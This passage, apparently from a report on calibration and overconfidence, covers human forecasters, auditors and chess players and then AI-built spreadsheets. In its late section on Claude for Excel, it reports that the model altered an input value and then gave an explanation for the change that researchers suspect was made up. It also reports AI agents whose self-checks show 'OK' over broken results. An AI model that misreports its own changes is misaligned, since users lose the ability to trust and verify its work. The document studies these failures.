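This evidence depends on the models, but not on how forecasters interpret a question about probability. A forecaster might rely on her own analysis because she overrates it, or because a forecast that matches everyone else's wouldn't attract clients. Broer and Kohlhas accept that the excessive revisions alone would fit either motive.

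Extreme forecasts raise the same difficulty. In *Forecaster overconfidence and market survey performance*, Deaves, Lei and Schröder found that the weaker forecasters in a German stock market panel tended to make extreme predictions, and took this as a sign of overconfidence. Overconfidence may be the cause, since a person who trusts a faint signal too much will predict something far from the consensus. But extreme predictions are also usually less accurate, so the people who make them would tend to rank as weak whatever they believed about their own skill.

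Du and Budescu examined a much larger sample of more than 200,000 annual earnings forecasts by analysts for over 5,000 companies. In Fordham University's *How Over-Confident Are Financial Analysts?*, Budescu also describes a "strong and persistent pattern" of overconfidence. He adds that some fields have more uncertainty that nobody can remove, so a poor record in finance need not mean that analysts are worse judges than people in more predictable fields.

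### Rewards for sounding sure

Forecasters sell their judgement, and clients may prefer those who sound certain. Orrell notes that a forecast of 1% growth sounds impressive, whereas a forecast of between minus 2% and 4% might lead policymakers to consult someone else. A forecaster might therefore state narrower ranges than she believes in, which would give her a high confidence ratio even if she were not overconfident.

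There is good evidence that confidence persuades people even when it shouldn't. The New Yorker describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Wells staged a theft and asked witnesses to identify the culprit. Jurors found the more confident witnesses more convincing, although confidence barely predicted who was right. The students who expected experts to be both more precise and more often right would probably have been disappointed by an expert who gave intervals wide enough to reflect their uncertainty.

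Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)*, tested whether advisers respond to such incentives. People expressed more overconfidence when advising others than when making judgements in private. They exaggerated most when others would assess their competence and when looking competent served their interests. They kept exaggerating even after the people they advised had penalised them for it, so they were not merely giving their audience what it wanted. Their private judgements were overconfident too, so showing off accounted for only part of their overconfidence.

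Exaggeration meant to impress readers probably accounts for less of the overconfidence in the surveys. The Philadelphia Fed publishes individual forecasts under code numbers instead of names, and finance chiefs can answer the Duke University survey that Ben-David and colleagues used anonymously, as about half do. A forecaster gains little by impressing readers who don't know who she is. But she might copy numbers she has already given to clients into the survey, and her answers would then contain the same exaggeration. Researchers could check by comparing the ranges that a firm publishes with the ones its economists give anonymously.

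Finance chiefs' corporate decisions are some evidence that their survey answers reflect what they believe. Firms whose finance chiefs gave narrower intervals invested more and carried more debt, and investment rose in the years after such a person took the job. An executive who privately expected large swings in the market would have good reason to borrow less, whatever he wrote on the survey. Ben-David and colleagues do not claim that overprecision caused the borrowing, and a firm that already planned to expand may have hired a bolder finance chief.

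## Occupations with regular feedback on accuracy

The economists in the Philadelphia survey became more accurate with experience, but also more confident, so they stayed about as overconfident as before. People in a few other occupations judge their own accuracy far better. Weather forecasters are the standard example. The usual explanation is that people in these occupations regularly find out whether they were right.

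### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has attached a probability of rain to its public forecasts since 1965. A forecaster who says 30% knows by the next day whether it rained, and within a year or two has hundreds of forecasts to compare with the record. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities both for rain and for the highest and lowest temperatures. ("Reliable" is the meteorologists' word for well calibrated.)

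*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* plots a calibration curve for forecasts of rain beside one for physicians' diagnoses of pneumonia. The forecasters' curve almost follows the line of perfect calibration. Most of the physicians' points lie well below it, because patients had pneumonia less often than the physicians thought.

*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, an analysis of the Weather Service's rain probabilities, found the forecasters relatively well calibrated but somewhat weak in resolution, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. The meteorologists whom Murphy and Winkler studied had an average Brier score of 0.13 for next-day rain. A person who forecast a 15% chance of rain every day would also score 0.13 in a place where it rains on 15% of days.

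Weather forecasters have advantages besides feedback. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, point out that forecasters have a great deal of information, including the output of statistical techniques, and long practice in putting numbers on their uncertainty. The people who use the forecasts also tell them how to improve. Forecasters are fairly similar to professional modellers because they start from a model's output and decide how far to trust it. For some kinds of weather, forecasters' judgement was more accurate than the statistical techniques.

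A forecast of rain also has no effect on whether it rains. In many other jobs, people act on their predictions in ways that make them hard to test. Wright and colleagues borrow the psychologist Hillel Einhorn's example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. They tip badly, and he concludes that he is a good judge of customers. A physician who treats a suspected case of pneumonia and sees the patient recover may still not know whether it was pneumonia. Modellers have the same difficulty whenever a firm drops a project because the model predicted a loss, since nobody will ever know what the project would have earned.

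### Bridge players and blackjack dealers

Keren (1987) found that expert bridge players were well calibrated. In bridge, one pair of players undertakes to win a certain number of tricks, and a few minutes later everyone at the table knows whether it succeeded. Panko notes that expert players also analyse the result of every hand in detail afterwards.

Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands in a working week. *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers* (Wagenaar and Keren, 1985) compared them with statistical experts and lay people. According to Wright and colleagues, the dealers were no better calibrated than the lay people when they judged how often certain types of hand occur. Wagenaar and Keren suggested that the dealers had no motive to pay attention. A dealer follows the house's rules whatever the cards are, and doesn't need to know the odds.

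The contrast suggests that people learn from the results they see only if they use them. However, a person with a poor sense of the odds can deal blackjack for a whole career but is unlikely to become an expert at bridge, so some of the bridge experts' good calibration may be a reason for their success rather than something the game taught them.

Bridge players can also be overconfident about their own results. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their results for each session and learned the actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to the others, and their memory of past results was unbiased, but they predicted better results than they got. These players were not all experts, which may explain part of the difference from Keren's finding. They may also have predicted the results they hoped for, since a player who remembers averaging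 50% can still believe that the next session will be better.

### Auditors and lawyers

Tomassini and colleagues (1982) asked professional auditors to give intervals for account balances in financial statements, a task close to their normal work. McKenzie and colleagues report that the auditors were underconfident at the 50% and 80% levels, where their intervals were too wide. Their 98% intervals were slightly too narrow and contained the true balance 93% of the time.

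For the 98% intervals, the confidence ratio is only 1.05 (98/93). The auditors missed three and a half times as often as they should have (7% against 2%), but people in the early experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed missed 20 to 50% of the time with 98% intervals. One of the COVID-19 models, DeepGLEAM, erred in the same two directions.

It is hard to tell whether auditing made the auditors so careful, because the study had no comparison group of novices. The researchers also gave the auditors detailed training in subjective probability first, then let them review their answers, consult the researchers and change their minds. The study does show that professionals can give sensible intervals for quantities in their own field after training and a chance to revise their answers, neither of which the finance chiefs or the British COVID-19 experts had.

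Lawyers also learn how their predictions turned out. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers set a goal for a current case and estimated their chance of achieving it. The researchers compared these estimates with the results once the cases were over. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Women were slightly better calibrated than men. Some of the lawyers had first written down reasons why they might fall short, but this didn't improve their calibration.

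A lawyer's feedback is much poorer than a weather forecaster's. A case can take years, no two are quite alike, and the result depends partly on the lawyer's own work. A lawyer who loses after giving herself a 70% chance of winning may have misjudged the case, argued it badly or been unlucky, and she can't rerun the trial to find out.

### What feedback has to contain

Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why experts are well calibrated in some occupations but not in others. He found that good judgement depends on repeated chances to learn, with clear and regular feedback. In Panko's summary, experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent and detailed feedback on their error rates. Wagenaar and Reason (1990) likewise stressed the need to systematically compare large numbers of predictions with outcomes.

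A few results give a modeller very little evidence of whether her confidence is justified. Suppose she gives each of her models a 90% chance of being right, but only 70% are right in the long run. There is a 53% chance that four or five of her first five models will be right, which would give her no reason to doubt herself. After 50 models, she will have got about 35 right when she expected 45, a gap far too big to blame on luck. A weather forecaster can collect 50 results in a couple of months, but a modeller who finishes five models a year will need ten years, even if someone audits every one.

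The 50 predictions also have to be similar enough to count together, and she has to have written down a probability for each. If she only remembers feeling "quite confident", she can't tell whether getting 35 out of 50 right is worse than she expected. Wright and colleagues add that people rely on unaided memory to store and sort past outcomes, and seldom look for evidence that they were wrong. Quick results help because she still remembers why she was confident. The results also have to be unambiguous, because someone who can blame the client's changes for a wrong cost estimate will learn little from it.

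People may not need to state explicit probabilities to avoid overconfidence. Bridge players show little or no overconfidence, and although they have to weigh the odds of different lines of play, they do not normally write them down. Professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence, but they do state odds, and they lose money when those odds are wrong.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) also gives a mathematical reason to expect poor calibration without feedback. A person who has consistent beliefs but never learns the outcomes can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if she thinks the events are independent. Suppose an engineer uses the same assumption about the soil in ten designs, and all ten will work if it is right and fail if it is wrong. If she is 90% sure of the assumption, she can reasonably give each design a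 90% chance of working, but she expects either ten or none to work, not nine. If she sees the first design tested before she judges the second, she will know whether the assumption holds and can correct the other nine estimates.

This evidence makes the feedback explanation plausible, but comparing occupations can't prove it. Tomorrow's rain is easier to predict than economic growth two years ahead, so the hard-easy effect alone would make weather forecasters look less overconfident than economists. Experiments in which researchers control the feedback are a better test.

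### Training people to judge their own accuracy

In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered long series of questions, stated how likely each answer was to be right, and then learned whether it was. Their overconfidence fell, but the improvement carried over to only some other kinds of task. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks even before the training.

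*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes the training in Lichtenstein's experiment as 45 minutes of instruction followed by 22 one-hour sessions. It also mentions a later experiment by Stone and Opel (2000) with six two-hour sessions. Training helped in both, but the benefits faded with time and were limited outside the setting where people had learned. Two years after the first experiment, Lichtenstein and Kadane wrote that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

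Panko reports that Arkes and colleagues (1987) eliminated overconfidence more quickly, by giving people five problems that were harder than they looked and then telling them how they had done. Five problems are far too few to show anyone their long-run accuracy, so the participants probably just learned that the questions were tricky and that they should trust themselves less. That would lower their confidence without helping them spot which answers were wrong. Panko's own warnings to spreadsheet builders may have worked in much the same way.

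Because calibration training has limited transfer, a firm that trains its modellers with general-knowledge quizzes could make them well calibrated on those questions but leave them as sure of their spreadsheets as before. Panko points to software inspection as a better approach, because inspectors report the errors they find after each inspection. These reports show programmers the mistakes in their own work and give them a reason to keep testing.

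### Forecasting tournaments

The largest test of calibration over several years was a forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the American government. Ordinary people forecast world events, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election or whether the United Nations would recognise a Palestinian state. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, made over three years by 2,860 volunteers in one research group, the Good Judgment Project.

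Forecasters had to give a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. They could revise these probabilities as often as they liked until the question closed. They regularly saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard, but they received $150 or $250 a year for taking part, regardless of accuracy. Moore and colleagues measured a forecaster's confidence as the probability she gave to the outcome she considered most likely, and Campbell and Moore later used the same measure for economists.

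On average the forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, for a confidence ratio of 1.03. The economists' ratio was 2.3. Some of that difference arises because most of the tournament's questions had only two possible answers, so a person who guessed would be right about half the time, whereas the economists had to choose among many ranges of growth or inflation.

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to take an hour's training or none.

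| | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference score | Confidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points | 1.07 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points | 1.03 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points | 1.05 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points | 1.01 |

The training encouraged people to start with how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and gave them a short test with feedback. For people working alone, the hour of training cut overconfidence by about half, and the effect lasted all year. That is a much larger improvement for the time spent than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff got from 22 sessions, perhaps because the forecasters kept using what they had learned and seeing their scores. Overconfidence fell almost as much among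 people in teams, but that fall was not statistically significant.

Teams mainly became more accurate, as Panko's groups of three did. Moore and colleagues suspect that the teams avoided the usual dangers of group discussion because their members were strangers who met only online and had no task except to forecast well. A modelling team whose members have to please the same manager might behave differently.

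The forecasters did worst when they were certain. They gave 7.8% of their forecasts a probability of 100%, and only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Certainty was especially unreliable when a question had just opened.

They were also modest about their expertise, though slightly overconfident in their forecasts. In the second year they placed themselves in one of five equal groups, from least expert on the question (1) to most expert (5). The average should have been 3, but it was 2.44. Moore and Healy expect this combination of modesty and overconfidence on hard tasks.

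At first sight the tournament is good evidence for the feedback explanation, but one result counts against it. If people learn calibration from feedback, those in their third year should have been better calibrated than newcomers, and they were not. Even the people who worked alone without training were overconfident by only 4.3 points, compared with an average of 9 points in a review of earlier studies. Moore and colleagues still suspect that feedback mattered, but they accept that they should have seen an improvement. (Their article contradicts itself on whether calibration improved within each year.)

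People in the tournament may have been careful because they knew they would be scored, regardless of what they then learned from the scores. Everyone expected to be scored, so the tournament can't show how much this mattered. A firm could easily test this on its modellers by telling half of them that an auditor will check, asking all of them for the probability that a model is right, and comparing the two groups' answers.

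The kind of question may matter as much as the feedback. Tetlock (2005) found that political experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, by more than 20 on long-term forecasts in their own fields, and by only about 3 on short-term forecasts outside their fields. The experts did not get timely, unambiguous feedback on any of these forecasts, so feedback can't explain the difference.

The volunteers were unusual as well. More than 60% had a master's degree or a doctorate, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. Unlike consultants or pundits, they had little to gain by sounding confident.

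### Chess players

If regular and precise feedback were enough to correct people's confidence, tournament chess players should have almost none to correct. Each has a public Elo rating, a number that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5.

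In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, the players estimated their true ability at 89 points above their rating. The pattern was consistent with overconfidence in every demographic group the researchers examined.

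The Elo formula predicts that a player who is 89 points better than an opponent will score about 62.5% against them. The average player therefore claimed to be good enough to score 62.5% against people with the same rating, when the rating implies 50%, which gives a confidence ratio of 1.25. Heck and colleagues describe this as outscoring an equal opponent "by nearly 2 to 1", though 62.5% is closer to 1.7 to 1. Dividing the claimed rating by the actual one would be meaningless because an Elo rating has no true zero.

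One year after claiming a higher rating, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached it, which suggests that most were not simply improving faster than their ratings showed. A rating can lag behind ability, particularly for a child who has had a few months of good coaching, because it reflects past games and changes only when someone plays. Some of the players may have played too few games for their ratings to move far, and others may need more than a year. But people with nearly two decades of tournament experience are not usually improving fast. They also can't all rise at one another's expense, since the points one player gains come largely from the opponent.

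Players with low ratings overestimated themselves the most, while those at the top were well calibrated. Imperfect self-knowledge would produce some of this pattern, as it did in Krueger and Heck's simulation. But the errors in that simulation cancelled out, so imperfect self-knowledge can't explain why the players overestimated themselves by 89 points on average.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* calls the results perhaps the strongest evidence yet for overconfidence. The researchers registered their plans in advance and repeated the survey, so the finding is hard to doubt. The study shows less about the effect of feedback, because it had no comparison group of players without ratings. Such players might have overestimated themselves by 300 points, in which case the ratings would have removed most of the error.

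Chess players also get different feedback than weather forecasters do. A rating measures how well a player plays, but nobody records and scores her estimate of her own strength. A forecaster who says 90% too often sees that those events happened less than 90% of the time. This difference may be why accurate ratings don't correct chess players' beliefs about their strength, although it doesn't explain the bridge players, who made a definite prediction before each session and still overestimated their results.

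People can also accept a bad result and blame something other than their ability. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020) describes an experiment in which students took five tests and a computer deliberately gave them credit for only some of their correct answers. Suppose a student gets six answers right but believes she got eight, and the computer gives her three marks. It has credited half of her correct answers, but she will think it credited only three in eight.

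Overconfident students considered the marker less accurate than other students did. The theory that Marray and colleagues were testing also predicted that this belief would grow stronger with each disappointing mark. They found no evidence of that, and the students seem to have blamed the marker from the start.

Modellers have many more excuses for their errors than chess players, who can blame little except bad luck and a rating that is slow to update. When a cost forecast is wrong, the client may have changed the design, a supplier may have sent the wrong prices, or the economy may have shifted. Panko cites work by Shanteau and Phelps (1977) in which experts who found they were wrong often attributed the error to something else. Because such explanations are sometimes correct, they are hard to refute.

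### Weighting experts by their calibration

Because experts' confidence is hard to change, the people who rely on them can instead decide which experts to trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, called the classical model. Analysts have used it in nuclear safety, at the volcano observatory on Montserrat and in the World Health Organization's estimates of foodborne disease. Colonna and colleagues applied its scoring rules to the COVID-19 models.

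The analyst asks each expert the questions that matter, whose answers nobody knows, and others whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert typically gives three values, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

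The expert's statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would by chance depart from those shares at least as much as the expert did. The table shows three imaginary experts who each answer ten test questions.

| | Lowest range | Second | Third | Highest range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Well-calibrated expert | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
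| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Expert with very wide intervals | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |

The expert with very wide intervals scores well on statistical accuracy because ten questions are too few to show that she is underconfident. Her answers may still be useless, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower intervals. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can set it to zero if statistical accuracy is too low.

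Calibration dominates the result. If the first two experts are equally informative, the well-calibrated one gets more than 300 times as much weight as the overconfident one. Nobody has to persuade the overconfident expert that her intervals are too narrow, because she can give the answers she believes in and they will hardly affect the combined forecast.

In 33 professional expert-panel studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. If all 320 had been perfectly calibrated, only about 16 would have scored below 0.05 by chance. The experts were answering questions from their own fields, with hours of preparation and interviews, so hasty answers to trivia can't explain the low scores.

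At least one expert was acceptably calibrated in 25 of the 33 studies. In 26 of the 33, weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than two simpler ways of averaging. That comparison overstates the method's advantage because it uses the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When researchers set the weights on some of the questions and checked them on the rest, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who practise the method, and it would be more convincing if outsiders had collected some of it.

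Weighting panel members' estimates works only if at least one member is reliable, and in eight of the studies none met that standard. An office with only one modeller can't use weighting, but it could widen the modeller's intervals to match their past accuracy.

Good test questions are also hard to find. They have to come from the experts' own field, because Cooke and his colleagues found that performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance in that field. A firm of cost modellers could give each modeller the original plans of its finished projects that someone else had worked on and ask for a range for the final cost. Asking the modellers to rate one another would be easier, but in the few studies that tried it, the experts ranked highest by their colleagues tended to perform worse on the test questions.

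## Models built by AI and checked by people

In most of the cases so far, the people whose confidence mattered had done the work themselves. When AI builds a spreadsheet, there are two perceived accuracies to measure. The person who accepts the spreadsheet has some idea of how likely it is to be right, and the AI will also state a probability if someone asks for one. (Like a COVID-19 model's interval, that probability is an output, and it need not reflect a belief.)

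Suppose an AI system builds 100 models and gives each a 90% chance of being right, but only 60 are. Its confidence ratio is 1.5. A modeller then checks them, rejects 20 of the faulty ones and accepts the other 80, of which 60 (75%) are right. If she is 90% sure of each model she accepts, her ratio is 1.2. Her checking has removed half of the faulty models, but she is still overconfident about the ones she accepts. If she had accepted all 100 with the same confidence, her ratio would also have been 1.5.

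### The problem of confidence

Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, use "the problem of confidence" to mean the difficulty of knowing whether someone else's spreadsheet is right. The problem is the same whether a colleague, a student or an AI system built the spreadsheet. Anyone can quickly see whether the inputs are in separate, labelled cells and whether the results come from formulas. Accuracy is much harder to confirm. A tester needs cases with known answers, but people usually build a model because nobody has worked out the answer yet. Setting every input to 0 or 1 will expose some errors, but it can't prove that the formulas are right.

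Grossman and colleagues tested Excel AI, a customised version of ChatGPT. On eight very small problems, such as the cost of two apples a day for a month, it built seven good spreadsheets and one with typed numbers in place of formulas. They also gave it the wall-building problem from Panko and Sprague's experiment. One attempt produced correct figures without formulas, then an almost perfect model after a follow-up request. Another began just as well, but the follow-up request produced a damaged file in which some formulas were right, some were wrong and some were missing. Because the results were erratic, Grossman and colleagues thought the tool unsuitable for beginners, who could not tell a good spreadsheet from a bad one.

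They ran these tests on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Thorne's early tests date from the same period. He warned in *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation* (2023) that AI-written formulas were a new source of spreadsheet risk. By 2025 his results were mixed. Of the 20 AI models listed, 16 calculated the right bids for the wall problem. But when he showed AI models formulas for classifying triangles that contained four planted errors, none found or corrected the two errors in which a formula returned the wrong side.

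In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) report that newer products have made the earlier findings out of date. They gave Claude for Excel, an add-in made by the AI company Anthropic, five written problems, ranging in length from the wall problem to a 1,420-word teaching case about a power company. They compared the results with solutions they already trusted, then changed some inputs and compared again. They judged all five models correct. The cheapest version of Claude sometimes made glaring errors, but the two more capable versions did not.

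Five problems are too few to show how reliable the tool is. A tool that got 45% of such problems wrong would still get five in a row right about one time in 20. Some of the problems may also have been familiar, since teachers and students had given the wall problem to AI systems dozens of times. But Claude did equally well on an exercise that Grossman and Hsu believe no AI system had seen before.

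In the power-company case, Claude also changed one of the data values. This altered the sixth significant digit of the answer, a few thousand dollars in a total of $100 million. The error was too small to matter to a business, but if every error counts, only four of the five spreadsheets were right. A user who was 95% sure of each spreadsheet would have a confidence ratio of 0.95 if this error is ignored and 1.2 if it is counted.

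When asked about the change, Claude said the new value made the calculation more stable. That sounds reasonable, but Grossman, an expert in this kind of calculation, did not believe it. He and Hsu suspect that Claude made up both the value and the explanation, though they could not prove it without a separate investigation. A user without Grossman's training might well have accepted the explanation and become more confident in the spreadsheet.

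### Harder financial models

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) set much harder problems in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. Their test, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks written by finance experts, and the longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. They tested more than 20 AI agents, which are systems that carry out a long task without step-by-step direction. Each agent had to build a workbook from the inputs and instructions, then use it to answer a set of questions. The calculation counted as correct only if every answer was right.

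The best agents solved most of the easy tasks. The top agent calculated correctly 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and 45% of the time on the hardest group. A user who was 90% sure of the agent's workbooks would have a confidence ratio of 1.5 on the tasks of medium difficulty or harder and 2.0 on the hardest group.

Requiring every answer to be right is a strict standard. One task asks the agent to model a company's accounts day by day over a ten-year period and answer 130 questions about them. An agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each answer right would get all 130 right only 27% of the time. Only one agent got them all right. Poeltl and colleagues report no results for people on the same tasks, so the scores don't show that a professional would have done better.

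Poeltl and colleagues sorted the agents' failed attempts by cause. Among the Claude and GPT agents, which were the strongest, 85% of failures came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgement, and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the workbook. For the weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents misread and misjudged about as often as the weaker ones but made far fewer building mistakes, so misreading and misjudgement made up a larger share of their failures.

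Some agents that had to pay staff every two weeks paid the full monthly salary twice a month. Seven agents reported the balance of a company's share capital (933.6 million) instead of the change they were asked for (26.4 million). In one case, agents showed poor judgement by repaying debt only out of cash although the company had an unused line of credit. Competent analysts often disagree, so some answers that count as misjudgements might be defensible, but the test's creators revised the instructions to remove the ambiguities they found.

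Poeltl and colleagues did not test why misreadings persist, but one likely reason is that they are harder to detect than building mistakes. A broken formula shows an error message, and a balance sheet with a missing entry doesn't balance, so an agent that inspects its own workbook can find and repair the fault. A misread instruction produces a workbook that runs without errors but solves the wrong problem. Many of the errors people made on the wall problem were also misreadings.

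The checks that agents put into their workbooks rarely catch such mistakes, because they rest on the same reading of the task. One agent forecast each figure as the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. In dozens of workbooks, the overall error flag showed "OK" even though some individual checks had broken. In one of them, the formula behind the flag counted only cells containing the word "FAIL" and ignored Excel's error messages.

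The workbooks can also be hard for a person to check. On the harder tasks, agents wrote long formulas nested inside one another, and the Excel add-ins often left out notes on where assumptions came from or how formulas worked. Claude for Excel did something similar in Grossman and Hsu's tests when it compressed a whole model into one cell to show how the result changed with the inputs. The results were accurate, but a reviewer would have had to untangle the cell to find that out. Counting quality as well as accuracy, the best agent passed only 16% of the tasks. (The quality criteria run from clear labels to right-aligned numbers, so this figure says less about errors than the 59% does.)

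### AI models' confidence in their own work

If an AI system could identify which of its spreadsheets were likely to be wrong, users could concentrate their checking on those. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 AI models questions on general knowledge, reading, logic and other subjects, and had them estimate the probability that each answer was right. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, a confidence ratio of 1.1.

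Michael and colleagues also wrote a set of questions, called LifeEval, whose difficulty they could control. The AI is told a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses how long the person will live. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They worked out the real probability from American life tables, so lucky and unlucky guesses don't affect the comparison. Average confidence that a guess was within one year was 34.2%, when the real probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, called the hard-easy effect, also appears in studies of people.

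The averages combine two types of AI that differed greatly in calibration. Across all the LifeEval questions, the five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average confidence of 53.5% when the real probability was 54.2%. For the six simpler models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. All 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. The better calibration of the reasoning models suggests that newer systems may do better still, at least on short questions.

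Building a spreadsheet is more like programming than like answering a short question, and AI agents judged their own work much less accurately in a test on programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three AI models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. Another agent running on the same model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked.

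| Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference score | Confidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, 11 models | 88% | 79% | 9 points | 1.1 |
| LifeEval, within one year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 24.6 points | 3.6 |
| LifeEval, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points | 0.9 |
| Finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 points | 2.1 |
| Finished code, Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 points | 3.5 |
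| Finished code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 points | 2.3 |

A user could correct for these ratios if the reviewers gave working code higher probabilities than faulty code, but they hardly did. Across random pairs of one working and one faulty piece of code, the three AI reviewers rated the working one higher 51 to 58% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference could be chance. Agents that saw the task and the existing code, but not the proposed changes, did slightly better. That improvement could also be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking changes reassured the reviewers.

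Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. With ordinary instructions, the reviewers gave 72% of the faulty code at least a 70% chance of working, compared with 45% when they had to look for bugs. GPT's confidence fell almost as much for working code (11 points) as for faulty code (12 points), so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for faulty code, but the difference was not statistically significant. The people to whom Arkes and colleagues gave five deceptively hard problems may, like GPT, have become more cautious without becoming more discerning.

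An AI model's confidence in an answer may also depend on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six AI models answers to multiple-choice questions, presenting each answer either as the model's own or as the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for a confidence estimate. A user could therefore get a less overconfident estimate by pasting the AI's answer into a new conversation as if it were the user's own.

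Switching to a different company's AI is a less certain remedy. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, GPT was 23 points more confident in its own code than in code from other models, but Gemini was 19 points more confident in GPT's code than in its own. Confidence was too high in every combination. None of this research used spreadsheets, where a reviewer can see the calculated figures as well as the formulas.

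### People's confidence in AI's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The AI models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and most participants knew little about the subjects. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the AI's accuracy.

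Some of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They included many that the AI answered with low confidence, and it got only 50 to 63% right. A person who had learned from everyday use that AI is usually right would have looked overconfident on this set even if her view of AI in general was accurate.

Their findings on which answers people trusted don't have this weakness. People gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one about 60% of the time. The AI's internal probabilities, which people could not see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. This is worrying for spreadsheets, because Reithel and colleagues found that people trusted long, well-formatted ones the most, and AI agents can produce these in minutes.

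Steyvers and colleagues also tried explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure". These phrases lowered people's confidence, and when the wording matched the AI's internal probability, people became better at judging which answers were right. An AI that builds spreadsheets could similarly mark the assumptions it was least sure of. But this would help only if the AI tended to be less sure of the assumptions it got wrong, and the code reviewers' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

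People may also judge themselves differently after using AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as an office retreat and randomly gave some of them advice from ChatGPT. The advice made people more confident in AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also made people more confident in themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. The advice made no difference to people who began with average self-confidence. It seems to have made those who started out unsure of themselves more confident and those who started out sure less so.

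The effect on people's plans is clearer. The researchers had secretly removed some important steps from the advice. People who received the advice included 18% of the missing steps in their plans, while people who planned without it included 25%. Even so, plans made with the advice were more complete overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans made without it. But in a financial model, one missing cost can make the total wrong even if everything else is included.

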